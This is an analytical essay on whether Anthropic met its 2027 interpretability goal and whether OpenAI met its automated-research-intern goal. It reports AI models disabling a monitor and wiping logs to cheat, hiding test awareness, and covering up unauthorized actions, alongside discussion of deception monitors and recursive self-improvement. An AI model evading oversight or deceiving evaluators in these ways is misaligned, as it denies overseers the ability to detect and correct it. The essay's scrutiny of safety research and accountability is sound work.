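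Anthropic's March 2025 paper on the game reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks that provoked the model into revealing behaviour, and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed.

This is some evidence that auditors do better when they can examine more than a model's behaviour. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. There was also only one planted flaw, so three successes out of four give some idea of how often a team would find that flaw, but almost no evidence of what share of different flaws auditors would find.

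Automated auditors could make more trials possible, because researchers can run AI agents that do the blue team's job far more often than they can assemble teams of people. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on a benchmark where they had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the new interpretability tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is stronger evidence for interpretability than the 2025 game, because the auditors could not have found the answer by searching the data, although the problem was still planted.

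Researchers can make a planted problem more realistic by letting training produce it. Ball describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. It then asked the model to write a hard mathematical proof in real coding sessions, with a monitor checking for one particular cheat. When the model could not solve the problem honestly, it tried to shut down the monitor and wipe the log. It tried to get around the safeguards in 38% of sessions under one prompt and 86% under a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the original model.

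This is closer to a natural problem, since the researchers rewarded cheating in general rather than teaching the model each trick. However, it is a poor test of interpretability, because anyone reading the transcripts could see what the model was doing, and Anthropic's goal matters most for problems that do not show up in transcripts.

### What interpretability found in Claude

The tool that those automated auditors used, a natural language autoencoder, translates a model's activations (the numbers inside it at one moment) into ordinary text. Its two parts both start as copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of the activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together, rewarding them when the rebuilt activations came close to the originals. If the second part succeeds, the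 description must carry real information about what was going on inside the model.

A description can still contain false sentences, because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The first part could add a plausible detail that has little effect on the reconstruction. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

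They also used the tool on one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. It helped them diagnose several safety-relevant behaviours and revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, which a tester who read only the model's answers would have missed. The researchers then checked their findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

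This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can find something important in a real model that the model's output doesn't reveal. But the evidence consists of case studies, which show that the tool can detect unspoken awareness of a test, but not how often it misses it. Because the 2027 goal is to detect most problems, the misses matter as much as the detections.

Another method, the Jacobian lens, shows concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. For the question about Dallas, it might show "Texas" even if the model printed only "Austin". The lens averages many Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Some of these tables are very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into clusters and mostly discarded the clusters that gave poor readings.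 In their tests, the improved lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They asked readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Interpretability tools are becoming more useful because models are putting less of their thinking into words. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

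The goal has therefore become harder to reach since Amodei set it. More potential problems can now be detected only through interpretability, so a tool that would have detected most problems in a 2025 model might detect a smaller share in its successors.

Anthropic's formal claims about undetected problems are narrower than this aim. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. The four supporting arguments draw on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, the results of training it designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. By Anthropic's own account, each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. The report also warns that some misalignment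 that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. Even if all of this is correct, Anthropic could still be missing most of its models' smaller problems.

### Nanda's objection

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that the field would not deliver what many people hoped for. He discussed an argument he had once accepted, that people should look inside an AI because a deceptive one could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thought people who made this argument were holding those tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either.

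Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools. Sparse autoencoders make errors and miss things. Most of the best results came from toy models or language models that were already outdated. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the cleaner part, but he was not sure. A clever enough system might also learn to compute in ways the tools could not interpret.

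Nanda's other reasons are about proof, and they apply to the 2027 goal even if the tools improve. Researchers do not know what is happening inside a model, so they have no known answers to check an interpretability method against. Showing that something is absent is even harder. An auditor who finds no sign of deception might have missed it, and Nanda asked whether someone would need to understand 90% of a model to be confident, or 99.99%. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, since a positive finding can be checked in other ways.

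But Nanda's standard was much higher than Amodei's. He was discussing safeguards against superintelligence, and suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He could therefore be right even if Anthropic detects most problems in its 2027 models. He later edited the post to say that Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, which was the strongest claim Nanda was attacking. He was also unsure of his own forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people had not.

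He still wanted interpretability work to continue as one of several layers of defence. A probe, a simple detector trained on a model's activations, takes very little compute to run and could pass suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive check. Researchers might also use interpretability to make a model think it was not being tested, then see how it behaved.

One commenter on the post agreed with Nanda's central point but was more worried about what would happen if interpretability succeeded as a route to alignment. Another pointed out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its real reasoning, and suggested using interpretability to check one against the other. Anthropic's work on unspoken test awareness has since shown that this kind of check can work in at least some cases. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, took a view close to Nanda's and told VentureBeat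 that interpretability was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour.

### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had given up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues said they would now work on specific problems that stand in the way of AGI going well, choosing those that suited their skills and measuring progress by experiment. The team had already published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

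Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. It had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote that over the previous year it had moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside some basic science.

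Lindsey gave practical reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Developers needed to know what a model had been "thinking" at the time, and the interpretability team had put a lot of effort into those investigations.

It is unclear whether the new direction brings the 2027 goal closer. The team has given lower priority to a complete map of a model, which would be the best way to find problems that nobody had thought to look for. But the map was a long way off, and a monitor that catches unspoken misalignment in 2027 would help meet the goal more than a map finished in 2035.

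The investigations count for less because researchers were diagnosing problems that somebody had already noticed, and the goal was to detect problems. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company had seen from Claude in evaluations and internal use. These problems arose naturally, so they would make a good test set. Anthropic could publish how many interpretability had revealed first, how many it could have revealed, and how many it would have missed.

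### Where the goal stands in December 2026

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have restated, softened, graded or withdrawn the goal since April 2025. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap included a separate dated alignment goal that covered interpretability, but the company has since retired that goal. Anthropic writes on its interpretability team's web page that its techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect, but gives no date or target.

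Amodei's recent essays suggest that he doesn't think the problem is nearly solved. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down, and argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Ball, Amodei thought more time would help in four areas, including interpretability, which he again compared to a brain scan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) argued that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, and proposed that legislation cover testing and auditing. That goes further than the disclosure Amodei asked for in 2025, although an audit need not involve interpretability.

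If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than four weeks left, and nothing it has published shows that it has reached the goal. It has tools that sometimes reveal information missing from a model's output, and results on planted flaws, but apparently no detection rate for natural problems. Lindsey writes that methods of monitoring a model's internals need to be improved and evaluated, which suggests that much work remains. If the deadline is the end of 2027, Anthropic may still reach the goal, especially now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. Anthropic would have to specify what it was counting for others to agree that it had succeeded.

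Anthropic's goal appears to have lapsed under the definition used here, though less clearly than OpenAI's 2023 goal. OpenAI closed the team responsible for its goal, while Anthropic's team still exists and works on closely related problems. Amodei could also revive the goal by mentioning it again.

Hardly anyone seems to have pressed Amodei on this goal. When he published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, Kahn (2026) reviewed his record in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* but did not mention interpretability. Kahn checked Amodei's forecast from early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, and found it largely true at Anthropic but not elsewhere, where the usual figure was 20% to 40%. One reason to check that forecast first is that it had already come due. It also included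 a percentage that a journalist could compare with the facts.

Some people may still have relied on the interpretability goal. Amodei advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team in the same part of the essay. Prospective applicants can now learn from Lindsey's post that the team's priorities have changed, so Anthropic has given them at least part of the warning that Scanlon's principles would require. It has given no such warning about the 2027 date to any legislator who is waiting for a reliable scan before writing a law.

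Outside evaluators may soon be on Anthropic's premises and could ask about the 2027 goal. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving such evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with some. Ball reports that their contract lets them publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Their job includes checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and helping to assess how well its models are aligned. If they treated the 2027 goal as one of those commitments and asked Anthropic for its detection rates, they would come closer to a forum in Bovens's sense than the readers of an essay do.

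## OpenAI's automated research intern by September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated AI research intern by that month, and it published data to support the claim. By contrast, its Superalignment goal and Anthropic's interpretability goal had both lapsed. Whether OpenAI met the intern goal depends largely on what counts as an intern. OpenAI set no test in advance, and its description of an intern changed during the ten months before it declared success.

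### How the description changed

Pachocki introduced the goal on OpenAI's livestream of 28 October 2025. He said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use significant computing power and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". He did not say which tasks an intern would do or how often it would have to succeed. But he contrasted it with a later system that would deliver larger research projects autonomously, so viewers could infer that an intern would do smaller pieces of work with more help.

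Pachocki thought the goal was "quite close", based on models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can perform, measured by how long people would need to do them. He put the time horizon of models at the time at about five hours, because they could match the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. He expected time horizons to keep growing rapidly, partly because models could use far more computing power to think about each problem. He thought it would be fine to use entire data centres for something as valuable as a scientific breakthrough.

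Altman warned viewers that "we may be totally wrong". In a post on X the next day, he described the intern as "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and said OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach the goal.

Task length became part of the description in March 2026. After talking to Pachocki, Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review that the "autonomous AI research intern" would handle tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). In April, Pachocki emphasised how long a system could work autonomously.

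OpenAI first gave its full definition of "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that declared the goal met. The post defined it as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

| Element of the description | First appeared | In the September 2026 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers | October 2025 | No |
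| Uses a very large amount of computing power | October 2025 | No |
| Handles tasks that take a person a few days | March 2026 | Yes, with "skilled researcher" instead of "person" |
| Works autonomously | March 2026 | No, it works "under human direction" |
| Does well-defined tasks | September 2026 | Yes |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. Human interns work under direction, usually on tasks that someone else has defined, so anyone who heard "intern" in 2025 might have expected both conditions. The few-day standard had also been public for almost six months, so OpenAI did not invent it after seeing its results.

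The missing acceleration requirement matters more, because a system could do well-defined tasks under direction without saving anyone time if checking its work took as long as doing it. Pachocki's original wording ruled that out. OpenAI did write elsewhere in the September post that its findings fit the impression of many staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". But it used the phrase to describe what employees believed, and no longer as part of what an intern had to do.

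Altman's "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" could mean one system working on a very hard problem or many copies helping many people. Pachocki's remark about whole data centres suggested one system, but in September OpenAI mostly described researchers who each ran a handful of coding agents. Its post didn't say how many GPUs this work used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reached Altman's scale.

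The definition also doesn't specify how often an agent must succeed before it "can" do a task. An agent that finishes one in ten of the three-day tasks it attempts can do such tasks in one sense, but few managers would rely on it. OpenAI based its verdict on "our measurements" without saying which measurement was decisive.

### What the September figures measure

Most of the post's figures describe how much OpenAI's researchers used agents. The best known is 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. OpenAI counted eight hours of agent runtime as one workday, so this comes to 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human workday. One person could reach that by running four agents at once for a little over six hours. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human labour.

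*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the ratio as "more than three days of research output" for each human day. This treats runtime as output, but an agent that runs all night on an experiment nobody can use adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding an important bug. By contrast, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) explained that 3.1 times the runtime did not amount to 3.1 times the research.

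The median researcher used more than $600 of inference (running trained models) a day, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these figures at API prices, the rates it charges outside developers, so its own costs may be much lower. It counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Tunguz, an investor, estimated from OpenAI's chart that median spending was about $14 a day in late March. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, put it at about $50 in April and $150 in June. Employees would hardly have increased their use more than fortyfold in five months if they had found the agents useless. But they weren't paying for the agents, and their employer was trying to automate research, so the growth is weak evidence of how much each extra dollar achieved.

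OpenAI also reported that researchers contributed code faster with the agents, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest in data going back to January 2025. It noted that researchers' computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have let them run more experiments even without agents.

The evidence from internal support desks is stronger because it concerns work that people used to do. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them, though Kahn wrote that several had stopped. Posts also fell in a main channel where researchers asked other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. Troubleshooting is a typical intern's job, and agents seem to have taken over a real share of it. But most of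 these questions probably don't take a person a few days to answer.

OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced, the small pieces of text that models read and write, by type of work. It used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Tokens are a crude measure, since a decision about what to research next might take one paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also wrote that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, which is consistent with the small share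 for planning.

That division of labour limits how much agents can speed up research as a whole. Suppose a project consists of steps that people carry out one after another, and agents make some of those steps faster. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the steps that speed up, and s is how many times faster they become. If agents do half the work ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If they do that half instantly, the project goes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. OpenAI likewise expected the least automatable tasks to become the bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit, and did not expect the overall pace of progress to match its usage figures.

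### Tasks that take a few days

Only one set of figures in the September post is directly relevant to the few-day standard. OpenAI had an AI agent classify the tasks researchers had given to coding agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the coding agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty.

The longest tasks for which OpenAI described a result in the text of its post were four to eight hours long. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful ones had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition names tasks that take a few days, or perhaps 16 to 40 hours of work, which is two to five times the top of that range. OpenAI made no comparable statement about tasks of that length.

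OpenAI could have estimated longer tasks. Its earlier customer study, *How agents are transforming work*, measured the share of customers who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. That share grew faster than the shares for shorter tasks, though from a low base. However, the study counted requests, so it doesn't show whether Codex completed the tasks.

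Readers have misunderstood the intervention figure in two ways. Kahn described the tasks as ones that took agents four to eight hours, but the hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a human would take. An agent might finish such a task in twenty minutes or take two days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported this correctly. Tunguz wrote of engineers untangling "a 50% scrap rate", but the intervention figure includes only tasks that succeeded, so it can't show how many failed. If agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, 32 of them with help, more than half of the successes involved an intervention, but the scrap rate was 40%.

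An intern works under human direction, so an automated intern can receive help and still meet the definition. But the figure doesn't distinguish minor interventions from major ones. It would include both a researcher who typed "use the other dataset" and one who spent the afternoon rewriting the agent's code, although only the first had something like a capable intern.

OpenAI's method could also have made the success rates too high or too low, because it left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose 30 tasks out of 100 clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 50 were uncertain. The reported rate would be 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in longer and more exploratory work, where readers most need to know the success rate.

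On 18 November, OpenAI published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", that estimated how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that between March and October this rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

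These numbers allow a rough guess about longer tasks. Researchers who study time horizons often assume that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the success rate and t is the time a person would need, in hours. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups, the October figures give a = 0.53 and b = 0.46. The curve then predicts 17% success on a task of 24 hours, or three working days. Fitted to the March figures, it predicts about 3%. The true rates could be quite different, because the curve is fitted to only two points and 24 hours is well outside the range of the data. But if the October curve is roughly right, OpenAI's agents could complete some three-day tasks unaided by the autumn of 2026 but failed at most of them. They would do better under human direction, by an unknown amount.

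The improvement since March may not all come from better agents. The Rundown AI explained that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over those months. Researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. A changing mix can also make the agents' improvement look smaller than it is, because people who come to trust agents may give them harder work.

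Performance also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Both kinds of task could count as well-defined under OpenAI's definition. A single verdict on "the intern" therefore hides that the company had built one that did some jobs well and others poorly.

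### Whether the agents accelerated research

Pachocki's original standard, that interns should meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers, is arguably a better test than the definition that replaced it. The November follow-up also contained some evidence on this.

In a survey of 101 people described by the Rundown AI, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If everyone on a team contributed equally, six people with agents would be worth at least ten without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents worked at a company that sells agents. Even so, they would be unlikely to give that answer if the agents barely helped.

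Other staff who were interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They discussed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released around the time it declared the goal met, and credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better at coming up with ideas.

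Usage also kept rising. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day, four times the August figure, and agent runtime averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher. Udinmwen reported that some researchers' bills reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI grouped its November evidence into inputs, process and outputs, and usage belongs among the inputs. The outputs included lines of code and experiments, though neither necessarily means a better model.

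The evidence makes it likely that agents were meaningfully accelerating OpenAI's researchers by September 2026, at least in coding, troubleshooting and monitoring, but it does not show by how much. "Meaningfully" is a loose standard that a company can easily meet, which may be one reason OpenAI wanted a more concrete one.

### What METR found

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. It gives models tasks that people have also attempted, and uses the human completion times to work out each model's time horizon. This is usually the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

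*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days, which fits OpenAI's few-day standard well. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

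OpenAI declared its goal met eleven weeks earlier, when models were weaker. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Projecting back at that rate from 27 hours gives roughly 17 hours in early September, or about two working days. The comparison is rough because the model with the longest horizon may not have been OpenAI's, and OpenAI's researchers may have had better models than the public. But it makes the September claim plausible if the tasks have checkable answers and a 50% chance of success is enough.

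METR's exact horizons are less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed its method, which treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. There is therefore fairly strong evidence for horizons of a day or more, but weak evidence for any exact number of days.

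METR also tested models on work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, described two of these tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but started from a lower level.

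One reason for the gap is that developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can score the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when success takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The article quoted Sayash Kapoor, the AI researcher who had also commented on Anthropic's interpretability goal. He welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

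The term "well-defined" in OpenAI's definition therefore restricts the claim to the kind of task where METR found models strong, and excludes much of what people mean by research. For example, junior AI safety researchers are often asked to design a useful evaluation. METR's results suggest that an automated intern could write the code for one if somebody specified what it should test, but would probably choose badly if it had to decide that itself.

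### Benchmarks and OpenAI's own tasks

METR's results look much better than OpenAI's. In METR's tests, the best models had a 50% chance of completing 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed without help only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks delegated to them. Both sets of figures come from the same autumn.

In his essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert a general index of model ability into METR-style horizons. He required 80% success, which is closer to what an employer might want. For the same models, the converted estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI saw on its own work. For the best models of 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure. Those numbers imply an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes.

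Twelve minutes is surprisingly short for an intern that supposedly does a few days' work, but it is close to what the November success rates imply. The logistic curve fitted to them above reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. On that curve, success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so an agent can be unreliable on quite short tasks and still finish some very long ones.

Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. A researcher may forget to mention something that everyone on the team knows, or the data may be in a system the agent cannot open. Naam argued that benchmarks favor clear-cut problems because a computer has to be able to grade them, and he credited METR with trying to fix this.

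His critics replied, among other things, that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the jobs that researchers delegate were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them, and its horizon at that level would mean very little. METR can discard a broken task, or at least see that no person has ever completed it. OpenAI's logs contain no human attempts at the same tasks, so a failure could be due to either the agent or the assignment. The word "intern" implies a comparison with skilled human interns, but how often they would succeed on those assignments is also unknown.

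The internal figures are still the better guide to OpenAI's goal, because the company wanted a system to help its own researchers. METR's tests show that the models can complete tasks lasting a few days under good conditions, but OpenAI's data suggest that the company often lacked those conditions. On a lenient reading, where an intern may need help and fail often, OpenAI met its goal by September. If an intern has to complete most of the few-day tasks a researcher gives it, the published evidence does not show that OpenAI succeeded, and the November figures make success doubtful.

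### OpenAI as its own examiner

The day after the announcement, the technology site Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also listed three qualifiers that made the definition easier to meet: the tasks are well defined, a human steers, and the work lasts days instead of months.

A company that judges whether it met its own target can favour itself in many ways without lying. It can pick a convenient definition, choose the date range and decide which tasks count as uncertain. OpenAI also had an incentive to report success, since customers and investors would like to hear that it meets its targets. No one outside the company had the logs needed to repeat the classification. An AI agent did the classifying, so errors in how it judged other agents could affect all the results.

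In OpenAI's defence, it published evidence that weakened its own case and that it could have left out. It disclosed how often people had to intervene, and it acknowledged that agents did little planning and that more computing power might explain the rise in experiments. In an appendix, it set out its methods, called the measurements preliminary, and noted that the relationship between easily counted things, such as lines of code, and research progress was uncertain. In November it added the failures on inference code and the complaints about slop. It also wrote that it and its competitors should be legally required to track their progress towards RSI publicly.

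Naam, who doubted that agents were anywhere near as capable as forecasters claimed, thought OpenAI had "set the bar for transparency". He could make his argument only because the company had published numbers that a sceptic could use, which is a real benefit of following a dated goal with data. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, and OpenAI did not publish the success rate for tasks of a few days or the rate it considered sufficient, which are the figures a reader most needs to check the verdict.

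The same autumn, Anthropic instead gave outside evaluators from METR access to confidential data on its research and let them interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it had not run a controlled experiment.

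Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR, the outside examiner, published. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose when this happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, much as they have to take OpenAI's word for the intern, but METR did not set Anthropic's goals and would not be embarrassed if Anthropic missed them.

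The two approaches could be combined. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs could draw a random sample of tasks that skilled people estimate would take two to five days, have independent researchers judge the outcomes, and publish success rates with and without human help. This would not require OpenAI to reveal what its researchers were working on. OpenAI does not appear to have arranged anything similar before it announced that it had met the goal.

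In Bovens's terms, OpenAI voluntarily gave an account that included reasons as well as facts. Journalists and bloggers then judged that account in public, but they could not require the company to answer questions. OpenAI could have chosen a different definition, or said nothing, without breaking a rule.

### How people received the claim

Few commentators argued that OpenAI had missed its goal. They disagreed about how much it mattered that the company had met it.

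Cawley (2026), in the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, said that the intern would carry out "menial tasks". That undersells a system that people use to write research code and fix broken experiments, although it does reflect the system's lack of high-level planning. Willison treated the news as part of a wider change in programming. He thought that working with coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it had almost everywhere else. He also joked that RSI seemed to be the company's new AGI, because OpenAI had published two pieces about it on the same day, the intern announcement and Pachocki's essay on the growing risks.

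Others worried about where the intern might lead. In a headline, Help Net Security called the intern a milestone on the road to self-improving AI. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it agreed with what both companies had been saying about their own progress. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Two weeks later, Naam drew nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data, as he thought the gap between real work and the forecasts was growing. Both cared more about the speed of progress than about whether OpenAI had kept to a date.

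By then, the hedges of October 2025 had mostly disappeared. Gear Live wrote that Altman had said OpenAI "would have" an automated research intern by September 2026, which was much firmer than what he actually said. The press, at least, was now treating the goal as a commitment. This did OpenAI no harm because it declared success. If it had needed until December, reporters could have used the same sentence to introduce a story about a broken promise.

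OpenAI also used the data commercially. *The work now within reach*, a post aimed at customers, repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays while describing how agents could help organisations take on more ambitious work. The post said that people still set research priorities and judged results, but a business reading it could easily mistake the figure for a measure of productivity, as Fortune had, and plan its hiring around it.

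## OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028

On its October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set dates for building an automated research intern and an automated AI researcher. It says it met the first date, and the second is March 2028. In September 2026 it reported "strong progress". Many people would be relieved if OpenAI missed the second date, whereas missed research dates usually disappoint people. Kahn explained that many AI safety experts fear recursive self-improvement (RSI) could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly advance beyond people's ability to control them.

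### From "fully automated" to "under human supervision"

OpenAI's leaders have described the automated researcher in several ways. Pachocki first described it on the livestream, and discussed the goal again in an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) gave a third version in *Built for broad benefit*, and OpenAI gave a fourth in its post declaring that it had met the intern goal.

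| Date | What OpenAI aimed for or expected | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "fully automated AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects autonomously | Not mentioned |
| March 2026 | A system of many agents that tackles complex problems independently, in fields from maths to economics | "In charge and setting the goals" |
| June 2026 | AI doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research | Working "in tandem" with the AI |
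| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that advances deep learning and alignment | Supervising it |

The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treated the June version as a retreat from full autonomy, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The June version was vaguer, since a "significant fraction" could be 20% or 80%. It was also a forecast, since Altman and Pachocki called it an "internal belief" about what "may" happen. They still listed an automated researcher among OpenAI's main goals, but gave that goal no date of its own. In September, OpenAI again gave March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher.

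There is a good case that "under human supervision" only clarifies what Pachocki had always meant. Later in the OpenAI livestream, Altman asked him what people would do once AI had automated much of today's work, and he said that choosing which pursuits to follow would remain up to humans. A researcher can also be both autonomous and supervised, as when a university decides whether to fund a professor's project and then leaves the professor to run it.

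"Supervision" could cover very different amounts of human involvement. A system that was given a six-month project and checked once a month would fit both the 2025 and 2026 descriptions, while one that people had to correct several times a day would fit only the 2026 description. The September wording also leaves out "larger research projects", which was the clearest difference between the researcher and the intern. The intern works "under human direction" and the researcher "under human supervision", and OpenAI hasn't explained how those differ.

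The change therefore clarifies who is in charge, but it also weakens the target, because more systems would now count as a success. OpenAI published its full definition of an intern only when it announced that it had built one, and it could do the same for the automated researcher in 2028.

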